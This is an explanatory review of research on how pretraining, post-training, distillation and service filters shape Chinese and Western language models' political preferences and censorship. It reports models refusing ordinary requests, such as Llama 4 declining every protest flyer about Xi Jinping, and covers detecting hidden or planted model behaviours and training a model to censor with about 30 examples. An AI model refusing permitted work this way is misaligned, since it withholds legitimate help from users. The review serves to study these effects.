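The chat version scored +2.91, which corresponds to odds of about 18 to 1, or a probability of 95 percent. Its confidence interval of ±0.85 runs from roughly 8 to 1 up to 43 to 1. The base version scored −0.15, a difference of 3.06, so the chat version's odds are about 21 times higher (*e*^3.06 ≈ 21). The paper's abstract gives the change as an "18× shift in odds", but that figure matches the chat version's own odds rather than the increase over the base version.

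The strength of the preference depended heavily on the opponent. The chat model favoured China over Japan by about 80 to 1 and over the United States by 77 to 1, but over Venezuela by only 3 to 1 and over Indonesia by 2 to 1. The average therefore partly measures a preference against Western countries and their allies. The preference also varied with the subject of the dispute, from +0.54 for export controls on technology to +4.95 for sovereignty. But Bladon and Bent found almost identical averages for politically charged disputes as a group (+3.10) and for routine ones such as trade and maritime boundaries (+3.09).

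To reduce refusals, Bladon and Bent began the chat models' prompts, but not the base models', with a sentence saying that both sides had valid perspectives. They tested whether this difference mattered by using the sentence for both versions and then for neither. Qwen2.5's shift stayed between 3.20 and 3.35 on the questions they used for such checks. Rewording the question changed the size of the preference by up to 30 percent but never its direction.

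They do not report a similar check for the chat template, which was only in the chat models' prompts. Comparing the models this way may be natural, since people use chat models with the template. But part of the shift could come from the template rather than from a change in the model's preferences.

The effect was smaller in Chinese. Qwen2.5's base version was again neutral, at about −0.02, and the chat version scored +1.92, or 7 to 1, which was 0.99 lower than in English. Bladon and Bent suggest that the English score was already too high for Chinese to raise it further, but this would not explain why the score fell. In French the chat version scored lower still, at about +0.89. Claude, an AI model, translated the scenarios, and its word choices may have contributed to the lower scores. Most tests of censorship find the opposite pattern, with Chinese models keeping closer to the official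 line in Chinese than in English.

### The other six families

The table shows the English scores. The last column gives the share of probability the chat model put on the letters A and B, which indicates how much of its response the score captures. The base scores for the three Western models are calculated from the chat scores and from the ranges and averages that Bladon and Bent publish.

| Family | Base | Chat | Shift | Probability on A or B, chat version |
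|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 | 0.99 |
| GLM-4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 | 0.99 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 | 1.00 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 | 1.00 |
| LLaMA 3 (Meta) | about −0.2 | −0.96 | about −0.75 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | about −0.25 | −1.01 | about −0.75 | at least 0.97 |
| Mistral 7B (Mistral) | −0.73 | −2.77 | −2.04 | 0.09 |

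Three of the four Chinese models were more favourable to China in their chat versions than in their base versions, but only Qwen2.5 ended up clearly favouring it. Baichuan 2's chat version was indistinguishable from neutral, and GLM-4 went from a strong preference against China to almost none. Baichuan 2 favoured China only over Venezuela and Indonesia, the two countries over which Qwen2.5 favoured it least.

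Yi moved slightly the other way, away from China. Its chat version preferred China to the United States (+1.43) and marginally to Japan (+0.28), but favored every other country over China, most strongly Canada (−1.80). The direction of Yi's shift depends on how answers are scored. Yi often writes its answer as "(A)", so it gives 40 percent of its probability to an opening bracket, and GLM-4 puts practically all of its probability on a line break. Bladon and Bent supplied these characters themselves and measured the probabilities of the letters that followed. Without this correction, Yi's chat version scores −0.22, which would look like a small move towards China. The corrected figure is better because it covers nearly all of Yi's response, while the uncorrected one covers almost none.

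All three Western models moved against China. Mistral's large shift is the least reliable number in the table, because its base version gave the letters A and B a combined probability of 0.0004. Gemma's shift doesn't have this problem. No law obliges Google or Meta to train a model against China, so post-training can evidently change a model's preferences between countries without a legal requirement. That makes it harder to attribute Qwen2.5's shift to Chinese regulation. Alibaba may have trained its model to favour China, perhaps because the national standard lists harm to the national image as a risk. But Bladon and Bent point out that training meant to make a model helpful or harmless could also have changed its preferences as a side effect.

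### Seven families are few

Bladon and Bent conclude that post-training moves models in the direction expected from the developer's home country, as it did in six of the seven families. The result could easily be due to chance. If each family were equally likely to move either way, at least six of the seven would move in the expected direction in 8 of 128 cases. Counting equally lopsided results in the opposite direction doubles this probability to *p* = 0.125.

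A second test, which also accounts for the size of the shifts, gives *p* = 0.032. That result depends on including GLM-4, whose base version Bladon and Bent consider so unusual that they exclude it from their claim about neutral bases. Without GLM-4, five of six families match (*p* = 0.22) and the second test gives a *p* of about 0.07. The evidence for Qwen2.5 is much stronger because it comes from many scenarios within one family, but it covers only one developer's training.

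### Invented countries and a request to be neutral

To check whether Qwen2.5 favours China because of what it has learned about China's conduct, Bladon and Bent repeated the test with eight invented countries. Four had names that suggested a language, such as the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong and the English-sounding Bretherland. The other four, such as Terluna, were meant to suggest none. Qwen2.5's chat version rated Zhaodong highest (+0.88) and Bretherland lowest (−1.03). Mistral rated Bretherland highest and Zhaodong well below neutral.

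Qwen2.5's preference for a fictional country with a Chinese-sounding name can't come from knowledge of real events, so some of its leaning must come from the sound of the name. The name explains only part of the leaning, because the score of +0.88 corresponds to odds of about 2.4 to 1, far below the 18 to 1 for the real China. Bladon and Bent report these scores only for the chat versions. A base model might also associate Chinese-sounding names with better or worse conduct, so without its scores we can't tell where the association came from.

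Bladon and Bent also found that a standing instruction to answer "as neutrally as possible regardless of countries involved" weakened the preference in Qwen2.5's chat version but did not remove it. When they asked which country had acted more justifiably, the score fell from +3.09 to +1.37, which means the odds fell from 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1. On the opposite question, the odds of blaming the other country fell from 22 to 1 to about 7 to 1. Bladon and Bent write that more than half of the preference survived, which is true of the two questions taken together (54 percent) but not of the first alone (44 percent).

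### What happens when the models write out an answer

In the check most relevant to what users would see, Bladon and Bent asked each chat model to explain its reasoning in one or two sentences and then choose A or B. They collected 60 answers per model and scored a choice for China as +1 and a choice against it as −1.

Qwen2.5 averaged +0.03, or about 31 choices for China and 29 against, because it tended to choose country B whether or not that was China. In one scenario, it wrote that China's action appeared more justified when China was country B, and wrote the same about Indonesia when the two were swapped. Bladon and Bent then examined the probabilities behind the final letter. After averaging out the effect of position, they found a China-favourability of +0.84, or odds of 2.3 to 1. They count this as confirmation because the sign matches the main test.

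It confirms the direction of the preference, but the preference was far smaller than 18 to 1 and too weak to overcome a habit of choosing the second option. Someone reading the 60 answers would have seen no favouritism towards China. Bladon and Bent still describe the Qwen2.5 result as independent of the measurement method, which is hard to accept for the size of the preference.

Two Western models, Mistral and Gemma, showed the clearest leanings in their written choices, both against China, with averages of −0.50 and −0.42. LLaMA 3's choices were exactly balanced. GLM-4's were nearly balanced (−0.05), but the score based on the probabilities it gave the answer letters moved from −0.10 in the main test to −2.47. When Bladon and Bent replaced GLM-4's own reasoning with a fixed neutral text, that score was only −0.32, so the sentences it wrote before choosing produced most of the change. For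 Gemma, the neutral text alone moved the score from −1.01 to −2.35. A first-token score can therefore be a poor predictor of what a model will favour after writing a few sentences.

### How to read a neutral base model

Apart from GLM-4, the base models all scored between −0.73 and −0.15, so if anything they leaned slightly against China, including the three Chinese ones. This counts against the simplest version of the usual assumption, that training a model on a lot of Chinese text makes it favour China.

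The base models may still have leanings that this test did not detect. Qwen2.5's base version put 99.8 percent of its probability on the two answer letters, so it had clearly identified the text as a multiple-choice question. But it was predicting which letter would come next, and when the text gives no clue to the right answer, a good prediction gives each letter about half the probability. The model could make that prediction whatever it associates with China.

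Multiple-choice questions can measure what a base model knows. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest Qwen2 base model scored 84.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Exam questions have correct answers, and a model learns from its training text which one is likely to follow, but there is no correct answer to which country behaved more justifiably in an invented dispute. A researcher might learn more by letting the base model continue a news report about the dispute and counting how often the text blames each country, which is closer to what a base model has learned to do.

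Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models may have leanings their test does not bring out. Post-training may have created Qwen2.5's preference, or it may have revealed an existing association by training the model to treat such questions as requests for its opinion. They think the contrast within Qwen2.5 favours the first explanation. However, a test that works on the chat version may not detect the same preference in the base version.

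In the title of their paper, Bladon and Bent also go further than their comparison supports by blaming humans rather than data. Post-training uses data too, and people don't write all of it. Yang and colleagues say they aimed for minimal human annotation in Qwen2's post-training. They had Qwen models produce answers for annotators to rank, and generated further training examples automatically. Bladon and Bent say they can't tell which part of post-training is responsible.

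### What is known about DeepSeek

Bladon and Bent also tried an early DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-LLM 7B, but dropped it because its answers failed their consistency check. The check compares a model's scores when asked who acted more justifiably with its scores when asked who acted less justifiably. If the model has a real preference, the two sets of scores should be negatively correlated across scenarios, as they were for Qwen2.5's chat version (−0.62). The correlation for DeepSeek's base version was +0.91. It leaned towards the same option on both questions, so its scores reflected the wording or the position of the options. The chat version's correlation was +0.06, so its answers to the two questions were almost unrelated. Excluding the model was reasonable, but the study therefore doesn't cover the Chinese developer whose chat models have attracted the most attention.

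The closest thing to a DeepSeek comparison on sensitive topics examines the models' internal activity rather than their answers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) presents a method for finding behaviour that appears only under narrow conditions. The method compares activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a prompt.

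Researchers took the base version of a model and trained it further until its activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts matched those of the chat version. This removes the general differences between base and chat models. They then ran both models on 518 groups of ten prompts, where one group covered politically sensitive topics in China, and measured how much the activations still differed at the last token of each prompt. A large remaining difference means that the chat version processes those prompts in a way that the ordinary prompts did not reveal.

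For Qwen2.5-7B, the sensitive group scored 5.0 standard deviations above the level for harmless prompts on one measure of difference and 4.3 on another. For DeepSeek's 7B model, the figures were 0.9 and 1.8. The threshold for the top 5 percent was about 1.6, so DeepSeek exceeded it on only one measure. When Haselhorst and colleagues repeated the procedure with Meta's Llama 2 as a control, the Chinese topics fell below the average. This makes it unlikely that the difference appears whenever a base model is turned into an assistant.

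The result, obtained without multiple-choice questions, supports the view that post-training changed how Qwen2.5 handles these topics in particular, but it does not show what either version would have answered. Even Qwen2.5's signal was weaker than that of every model in which someone had deliberately planted a hidden behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues stress that the comparison can't show whether the developer intended the change.

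Apparently no one has published a comparison of how a DeepSeek base model and its chat version answer the same sensitive questions. Naseh and colleagues compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, but the V3 they tested is a finished chat model. Most of V3's outright refusals concerned the Tiananmen massacre. The lack of a base-model comparison may be partly due to V3's size. It has 671 billion weights, roughly 75 to 95 times as many as the models that Bladon and Bent could run on their graphics card.

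### Direct questions to Qwen3.5-9B

Bladon and Bent left out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong because scenarios with interchangeable countries can't cover real events. They suggest asking about these topics directly as the obvious next step.

The base version of Qwen3.5-9B answers questions on sensitive topics accurately when it receives them as plain text to continue. When it receives them in the chat template, it partly deflects or takes the official line. The chat version goes further and gets the highest possible official-line score in Frank's test.

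The base model's accurate completions show that its training text contained the facts, so missing information can't be why the chat version gives the official line. It is harder to explain why the base model becomes evasive under the chat template. Adding the template's markers doesn't change the weights, and a model that had only learned to continue ordinary text should not become evasive because of them.

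Many base models can't use a chat template. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base, from the previous generation, produces gibberish when prompted in chat format, so the researchers had to give it plain text instead.

Qwen explains part of the difference on the download page for Qwen3.5-9B-Base. The company trained the markers that open and close a turn so that others could fine-tune the model efficiently with the official template. Models learn to use such markers from text that contains them, so the base version has probably seen text in chat format. Qwen does not specify what that text was. If it included Alibaba's example answers on politics, the evasion under the template comes from post-training material introduced early.

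The base model may also be imitating censored chatbots. The internet now contains many conversations with chatbots, including Chinese ones that avoid sensitive topics. A base model that recognises the template as the start of such a conversation might continue it in the usual way, even if its developer never trained it to avoid those topics. Researchers could test this by replacing the official markers with plain labels such as "User" and "Assistant". Imitation would be more plausible if the evasion remained, and if it disappeared, the cause would more likely be whatever Alibaba used to train the markers.

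The measured effect of post-training depends on how the researcher prompts the base model. The chat version's answers differ a great deal from those the base model gives to plain text. They differ less from those it gives under the chat template, because the base model then already gives some of the same responses.

### Assistant data in released base models

Qwen's page for Qwen3.5-9B-Base describes the model as "pre-trained only" but lists its training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training", which may have been copied from the page for the chat version. A user asked Qwen in the model's public forum whether the base version had been trained on example answers, preferences or any other assistant data, but no reply appears there.

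Alibaba has described the practice more openly for earlier models. Yang and colleagues write that they mixed instruction data (requests paired with answers) into Qwen2's base training to make the model better at following instructions, and that previous Qwen models were trained similarly. They also used Qwen models to filter out poor text and to write some of the new training text.

According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba used the chat versions of Qwen2 to help choose text for Qwen2.5's base training by scoring its quality. A chat model trained under Chinese rules might give a lower score to an article on a forbidden subject, which would pass its preferences to the new base model even if the training data included no example answers. The report gives no sign that this happened.

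Newer base models from outside China, such as Llama and Mistral, may also have learned from the output of other language models. For this reason, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses an old OpenAI model, davinci-002, as its main example of a base model.

Bladon and Bent measured how widely each model's preferences differed across the eight countries, and GLM-4's results were the most suspicious. In the other six base models, this spread was between 2 and 9 percentage points, and post-training increased it, for example from about 4 to 30 in Qwen2.5. GLM-4's base version already had a spread of 20 points, which post-training reduced to 4. Bladon and Bent think the released base version may have been trained on instruction data, but they can't verify this.

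If it did, the data probably didn't teach the official line, because GLM-4's base version was the most hostile to China of all seven. This is a guess, but answers copied from Western chat models would fit that result better, since the three Western models in the sample also moved against China in post-training.

If a developer mixes its own assistant answers into base training, the base and chat versions differ less, and the gap between them understates the total effect of assistant training. Qwen2.5's base version was neutral between countries, so any assistant data it had seen did not produce a visible preference for China. GLM-4's shift of +1.36 is much harder to interpret because it may be the difference between two rounds of assistant training.

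## Which stage of production each effect comes from

A Chinese chat model's refusals and official-line answers could come from its pretraining text, from post-training, or from another model's outputs, if its developer used them as training examples. On a company's website, filters outside the model can also produce them. Bladon and Bent linked Qwen2.5's preference for China to post-training by comparing its base and chat versions, but few such comparisons exist for sensitive topics. Much of the other evidence is indirect and comes from Western models, which are trained on Chinese web text but whose developers don't have to pass a Chinese safety assessment.

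### State media in the training text

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models, for documents that share runs of five words with news that the Chinese state scripts or curates. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language documents, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent. State media can make up even more of the text in smaller languages, with up to 17.8 percent of all web data in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

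Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by continuing the base training of Llama 2 13B, an American model, on state-coordinated articles. After 6,400 articles, nearly 80 percent of its answers in Chinese about China's leaders and politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's. If the articles had no effect, the figure would be about 50 percent.

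*AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a model's answers before and after extra training on 64,000 articles. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said it was. After the extra training, the model called China democratic and used the Party's term "people's democracy".

This experiment shows that training on state media can shift a model, but its setup was unusual because the articles came last in training, with no other text mixed in. In CulturaX, there are about 60 other Chinese documents for each one that matches state media. The size of the effect in a commercial model could be quite different.

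Waight and colleagues couldn't retrain commercial models, so they asked the models the same questions in Chinese and English. In a blinded test, nine people compared the answers and rated the Chinese one more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3 percent of cases. Osmonbekov gives figures for individual models, from 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. The researchers saw the same pattern with Russia and North Korea. Across 37 countries, answers in the local language favoured the government more where the media were less free. No Chinese regulator made Anthropic or OpenAI train their models to favour the government, so the training text is the most likely cause.

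Translating a question may slightly change its meaning, which weakens comparisons between languages. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) avoids this problem by writing the same Chinese prompts in both Simplified characters, used in mainland China, and Traditional characters, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The words and grammar stay the same, but the model receives different characters and may associate them with different text.

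In one example, ChatGPT answered a Simplified Chinese prompt about the Uyghurs by describing their festivals and dances and mentioning "some tense relations" with Han people. It described camps, surveillance and genocide when the prompt was in Traditional characters.

The overall results for the seven Western models were less clear than this example. Ahmed and colleagues trained a classifier that distinguished censored from uncensored Chinese text with 91 percent accuracy. For GPT-4o and two Gemini models, it labelled significantly more Simplified than Traditional answers as censored, with no such difference on control prompts. Llama 3.2 showed a difference on the control prompts as well. For the two Claude models, the classifier labelled almost none of the Simplified answers as censored but a substantial share of the Traditional ones.

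The models also mostly refused more often in Traditional Chinese than in Simplified. The seven models together refused 9,835 times in Traditional and 7,850 times in Simplified, though Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for most of the gap. Ahmed and colleagues count a significant difference in refusals as evidence of censorship bias even when a model refused more in Traditional, which is hard to justify.

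Chinese web text therefore seems to make some models' answers in Chinese more favourable to the government, but there is little sign that it makes them refuse to answer. The American models in Pan and Xu's test refused at most 3 percent of the questions in Chinese.

However, Chinese developers start from a different mix of text, which the rules require them to filter. Pan and Xu quote an official report on a 2025 campaign by the internet regulator, the CAC. According to the report, BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and set strict standards for collecting web pages. A base model trained on such text may know less about sensitive topics than an American one. That could explain why a chat model invents an answer, but it doesn't explain an apology well. The explanation also fails for Qwen3.5-9B, whose base version describes sensitive events accurately when it continues plain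 text.

### Pan and Xu's case against text as the whole cause

Pan and Xu argue that training text can't fully explain why Chinese models refuse so often. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. The Chinese state censors and shapes text in Chinese far more than text in English.
2. If models learned to refuse from this text, each model should refuse more often in Chinese than in English.
3. The models did refuse more in Chinese, so text may play some part.
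4. The gap between the two languages within a model was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models.
5. Text therefore can't account for the whole gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that the gap between languages captures everything the text contributes. But a model uses the same weights for every language, so it can carry what it learned from Chinese text into its English answers. If it carried over everything, it would refuse equally often in both languages, and Pan and Xu's comparison would suggest that text contributed nothing, even if text had caused every refusal.

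Waight and colleagues observed this kind of transfer when extra training on state media made Llama 2 more favourable to the Chinese government in other languages as well as Chinese. The effect was largest in languages with similar writing systems, because these share tokens with Chinese. English shares few, so censored text should still affect English answers less than Chinese ones. The objection weakens Pan and Xu's argument, but it doesn't easily explain why the gap between Chinese and American models is so much larger than the gap between languages.

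The comparison could also overstate the role of pretraining text. If developers write most of their example answers to political questions in Chinese, post-training will itself make a model refuse more in Chinese.

Pan and Xu's other argument uses their 30 less sensitive questions, on which Chinese and American models differed much less. They reason that if weaker technology, different customers or unusual training text caused the refusals, the gap should be similar on these questions. This reasoning works well for technology and customers but less well for training text, because censors specifically remove material on sensitive topics, and a model trained on what remains would do worse on those topics.

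Pan and Xu also compare release dates. The version of ChatGLM they tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023, and it refused less often than any of the later Chinese models. They call this suggestive but note that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain it. Zhipu's later GLM-4 was the most open Chinese model in Frank's test, so the difference may be due more to the company than to the date.

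The wording of the refusals is better evidence for post-training than any of these comparisons. ChatGLM apologised and said that "as an AI assistant" it could only provide objective information. Newspapers and censored websites don't describe themselves this way, and in early 2023 the web had few conversations with Chinese chatbots for a base model to imitate.

It is harder to tell which stage makes DeepSeek behave differently on one subject in one language. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compares how DeepSeek and four Western models rated the acceptability of conduct in various scenarios. DeepSeek differed most when the scenarios were in Mandarin and concerned institutions, a category that includes corruption and governance. The paper attributes this to political content moderation, but training on censored Chinese text about corruption could have the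 same effect. DeepSeek was also the only Chinese model in the comparison.

A model that isn't subject to Chinese rules can also refuse to criticise Chinese leaders. Osmonbekov reports that Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, asked ten models, most of them American, to produce political criticism. They refused 34 percent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent of those about freer countries. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping, and one refusal included the explanation that such criticism could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. It also refused every request for a flyer about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. Ordinary training in caution can evidently lead a model to apply other countries' speech laws, and it may also cause some refusals by Chinese models.

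### DeepSeek's successive releases

Comparing successive releases from one company can hold most of the training text constant. According to China Media Project, DeepSeek built both R1 and R1-0528 from V3. In SpeechMap.ai's data, the share of complete answers in Chinese fell with each of these releases, from about half for V3 to almost none for R1-0528. All three models share V3's base training, so post-training is the more likely cause of the fall, unless DeepSeek added a lot of new text between releases.

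The English answers make this explanation more plausible. R1-0528 remained fairly open in English, slightly more so than R1. The gap between its Chinese and English answers was therefore wider than R1's, although both models had the same base training. Post-training alone can apparently create a language gap, which undermines the idea that such a gap measures the influence of training text.

Filters on DeepSeek's servers could have affected the figures if SpeechMap.ai used the company's own service. But a filter that blocks answers would mostly produce refusals or error messages, whereas R1-0528 generated new text. The original R1's answer about territorial disputes in the South China Sea was detailed and leaned towards the official view. R1-0528's answer began by calling China's claims "well grounded in history and jurisprudence" and then praised the country's peaceful approach.

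China Media Project thinks DeepSeek's success brought closer government attention. The company's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025 and attended a symposium chaired by Xi Jinping in February. By the end of that month, 72 local governments were adapting DeepSeek's model for their services. V3-0324, an update released within weeks, was more evasive than the original V3. This timing fits the change between R1 and R1-0528. It fits the earlier change between V3 and R1 less well, because R1 came out in January, before most of this attention.

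### Example answers and reinforcement learning

R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but Naseh and colleagues found that in the 10,030 cases of censorship they collected, it left the reasoning section empty and gave a stock reply. This suggests that DeepSeek trained R1 on political example answers that contained no reasoning. A model that had only picked up official phrases from the web would have no obvious reason to skip its reasoning on these questions in particular.

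Naseh and colleagues also showed that a developer needs very few examples to train a model to censor. They fine-tuned the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 reasoning examples plus some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 of these answers added, the model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan (95.5 percent). Its scores on mathematics and science tests remained close to those of a version trained without the censored answers.

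The rate was 82 percent with ten answers and rose to 98.5 percent when one fixed refusal sentence replaced them, perhaps because a single sentence is easier to learn.

As the researchers added more examples, the model censored more questions on sensitive topics other than Taiwan and more often skipped its reasoning on questions about biology, chemistry and physics. A developer that wants to censor one topic may therefore censor others by accident.

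Naseh and colleagues started from a Chinese chat model that gave the official line in nearly every Chinese-language answer, according to human readers in Frank's test. The 30 examples may therefore have extended an existing behavior into English instead of teaching a new one. Repeating the experiment with Llama would show how many examples a model without that behavior needs.

Censorship can also spread across languages. Naseh and colleagues translated the questions that R1 had censored in English, and R1 censored 99.6 percent of them in Chinese, 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi. The researchers suggest the differences reflect how much attention DeepSeek gave each language in training. It is also possible that DeepSeek wrote no Farsi examples and the behaviour carried over from Chinese and English.

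None of this rules out reinforcement learning as a cause. If DeepSeek's grading program gave low marks to any reasoning about Tiananmen, R1 would learn to leave it out, and the result would look much the same. A researcher could separate the two causes by asking the same questions of a version saved after training on example answers and another saved after reinforcement learning. Bladon and Bent, Frank, and Naseh and colleagues tested only base models or finished releases, so their results can't show how much each step contributed.

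### Whether copied models inherit the censorship

DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to make six distilled versions of R1, four based on Qwen models and two on Meta's Llama. Naseh and colleagues found that these models censored almost none of the English questions that R1 had censored.

Most of these rare cases concerned Tiananmen, and some look like direct copies of R1's answers. In one, the model introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1 in its reasoning and then refused in R1's exact words, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." Naseh and colleagues think the distillation examples may have included a few censored answers. The two Llama versions censored roughly 15 and 25 questions. Meta's own training probably doesn't explain this, because the researchers had removed any question that Llama 3 treated as harmful.

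The distilled models may have inherited more than refusals and stock replies. Cyberey and Evans (2025) report that these models also show a form of censorship they call "thought suppression".

Frank found that the distilled Qwen-7B model gave a high rate of official-line answers when asked in Chinese. Their source is also unclear, since they could come from R1's outputs or from the Qwen model it was built on. Testing the Llama versions in Chinese would help show which, because Llama's developer had no reason to teach the Chinese government's line.

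CTGT, a San Francisco company, tested a more recent pair of models. It used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with published weights. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, written by cgorlla for the company, describes the test. The researchers wrote 152 pairs of questions, each matching a question about China with a control. One pair, for example, covered the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four AI models from different companies scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated closely with 96 human scores (*r* = 0.948).

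On the main political questions, DeepSeek's scores on the China questions and on the controls differed by about 45 points, roughly seven standard deviations from chance. Every GPT-OSS model that CTGT trained with DeepSeek as the teacher stayed within one point of the original model.

This result is less reassuring than the title suggests, because GPT-OSS was trained on finance problems that contained nothing sensitive about China, and so had no censored answers to imitate. CTGT was testing whether the censorship would pass through unrelated data, an effect known as subliminal learning. Researchers in a programme run by Anthropic had found, for example, that a model can acquire another model's preference for owls by training on number sequences that the other model wrote. But this happened only when both models had the same base, and DeepSeek and GPT-OSS do not, so CTGT's result was to be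 expected from the earlier findings.

CTGT also has a commercial interest in the subject. Albergotti reports that it sells distilled models to companies in regulated industries, and that some of these companies hesitate to use anything derived from a Chinese model. CTGT's current models don't use Chinese ones, but it could offer these customers more if they stopped worrying about that. The company has published its questions and code, so others can check the test. cgorlla says CTGT plans to try a Chinese teacher with a Qwen student next, where subliminal transfer is more likely.

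CTGT's result is compatible with the Taiwan experiment by Naseh and colleagues. A model trained on a few censored answers can learn to censor, while one that learns only finance from a censored model probably won't, at least if the two are built on different base models. A company that distils a Chinese model for general conversation is closer to the first case, so it would need to check its training examples for political answers.

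### Filters around the served product

Someone who uses a chatbot on a company's website may never see what the model wrote. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied five services in March 2025: Baidu's chatbot, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. With three experts on Chinese censorship, they wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions and asked each one five times in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They also intercepted the traffic between the browser and each company's servers, which sometimes contained material that the page didn't display.

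The services blocked content at three points:

- **Input.** A filter rejects the question. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao did this very consistently when the researchers repeated a question.
- **Search.** A filter acts on the web pages that the service looks up for the answer. Some references reached the user's computer but never appeared on the page.
- **Output.** A filter stops or removes the answer. This was much less consistent, and sometimes a nearly complete answer reached the user's computer before an error message replaced it.

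When a filter deletes a nearly complete answer, training has evidently not stopped the model from writing it. Ablove and colleagues argue that companies need filters because training is too unreliable to meet strict legal requirements. The researchers chose questions to trigger censorship, so their results don't show how often ordinary users encounter it.

In manual tests, Pan and Xu found that some companies censor whole conversations and accounts as well as single answers. Baidu's Ernie Bot sometimes suggested a change of topic and then erased the conversation from the user's history.

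Filters can also affect researchers who reach a model through an online service instead of its website. cgorlla reports that OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, blocked some of CTGT's questions, so CTGT ran the models on its own machines. Naseh and colleagues note that R1's censorship persists when people download the weights and run the model themselves, so filters can't fully explain it.

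Search can also bring state media into an answer, even if the model's training text contained little of it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* reports that when models draw on state media aimed at foreign audiences, their answers to the same question differ more across languages. Ablove and colleagues ran all five services with search switched on, as many users do, so the answers they collected may reflect the pages a service found as well as the model's training.

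## Chinese models on surveys of moral and social values

A view on whether Taiwan belongs to China is a position on one subject. General values, such as loyalty, respect for authority and tolerance of divorce, affect how someone judges many situations, most of them unconnected with the Chinese government. Training a model to give the official position on Taiwan may or may not change its general values as a side effect.

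Chinese rules mainly target the positions that models take. The "core socialist values" include some general values, such as patriotism and harmony, but none of the risks that companies must test for concerns divorce, abortion or casual sex. If Chinese models had distinctively Chinese views on these subjects, either the effects of the training would have spread beyond what regulators check or the models would have learned those views elsewhere.

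### Twenty models and two questionnaires

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two questionnaires to ten American chat models and ten Chinese ones, including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Ernie 4.5. All twenty answered more like Americans than like Chinese people.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0 has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality (whether people get what they have earned), loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them. One loyalty statement is "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country". The human answers came from 517 Chinese and 515 American participants.

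The World Values Survey is an international poll with 290 questions in its latest wave. Haslett and colleagues used the 19 that ask how justifiable an action such as divorce, euthanasia or terrorism is, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They had answers to these questions from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American participants.

Each model answered in English and in Chinese under three standing instructions, which gave it a Chinese identity, an American identity or no nationality. The researchers ran each of the six combinations 20 times and averaged the ratings for each item.

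### How the similarity score works

To compare a model with a person, Haslett and colleagues first standardised each set of ratings. They subtracted the respondent's average rating from every answer and divided by the standard deviation. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ*aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ*aᵢ*² × √Σ*bᵢ*²)

A score of 1 means the same pattern of answers, 0 means no relation and −1 means opposite patterns. For standardised ratings, this is the same number as the ordinary correlation coefficient. An invented example with four actions shows the calculation:

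| | Divorce | Casual sex | Corporal punishment | Bribery | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 9 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Person A | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Person B | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Subtracting the averages gives (4, 3, −3, −4) for the model, (3, 0, −1, −2) for A and (1, −1, 2, −2) for B. The standard deviations cancel out in the formula. For the model and A, the products add to 12 + 0 + 3 + 8 = 23, and 23 / (√50 × √14) = 0.87. For the model and B, they add to 4 − 3 − 6 + 8 = 3, and 3 / (√50 × √10) = 0.13, so the model is much more like A than B.

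Without standardising, the scores would be 0.94 and 0.79, because all ratings are positive and any two lists of positive numbers look similar. But standardising also removes information about how permissive a respondent is overall, leaving only which actions they find more acceptable than others. Someone who rated every action one point higher than A would still score 0.87 with the model.

### A large gap that hardly depends on the model's origin

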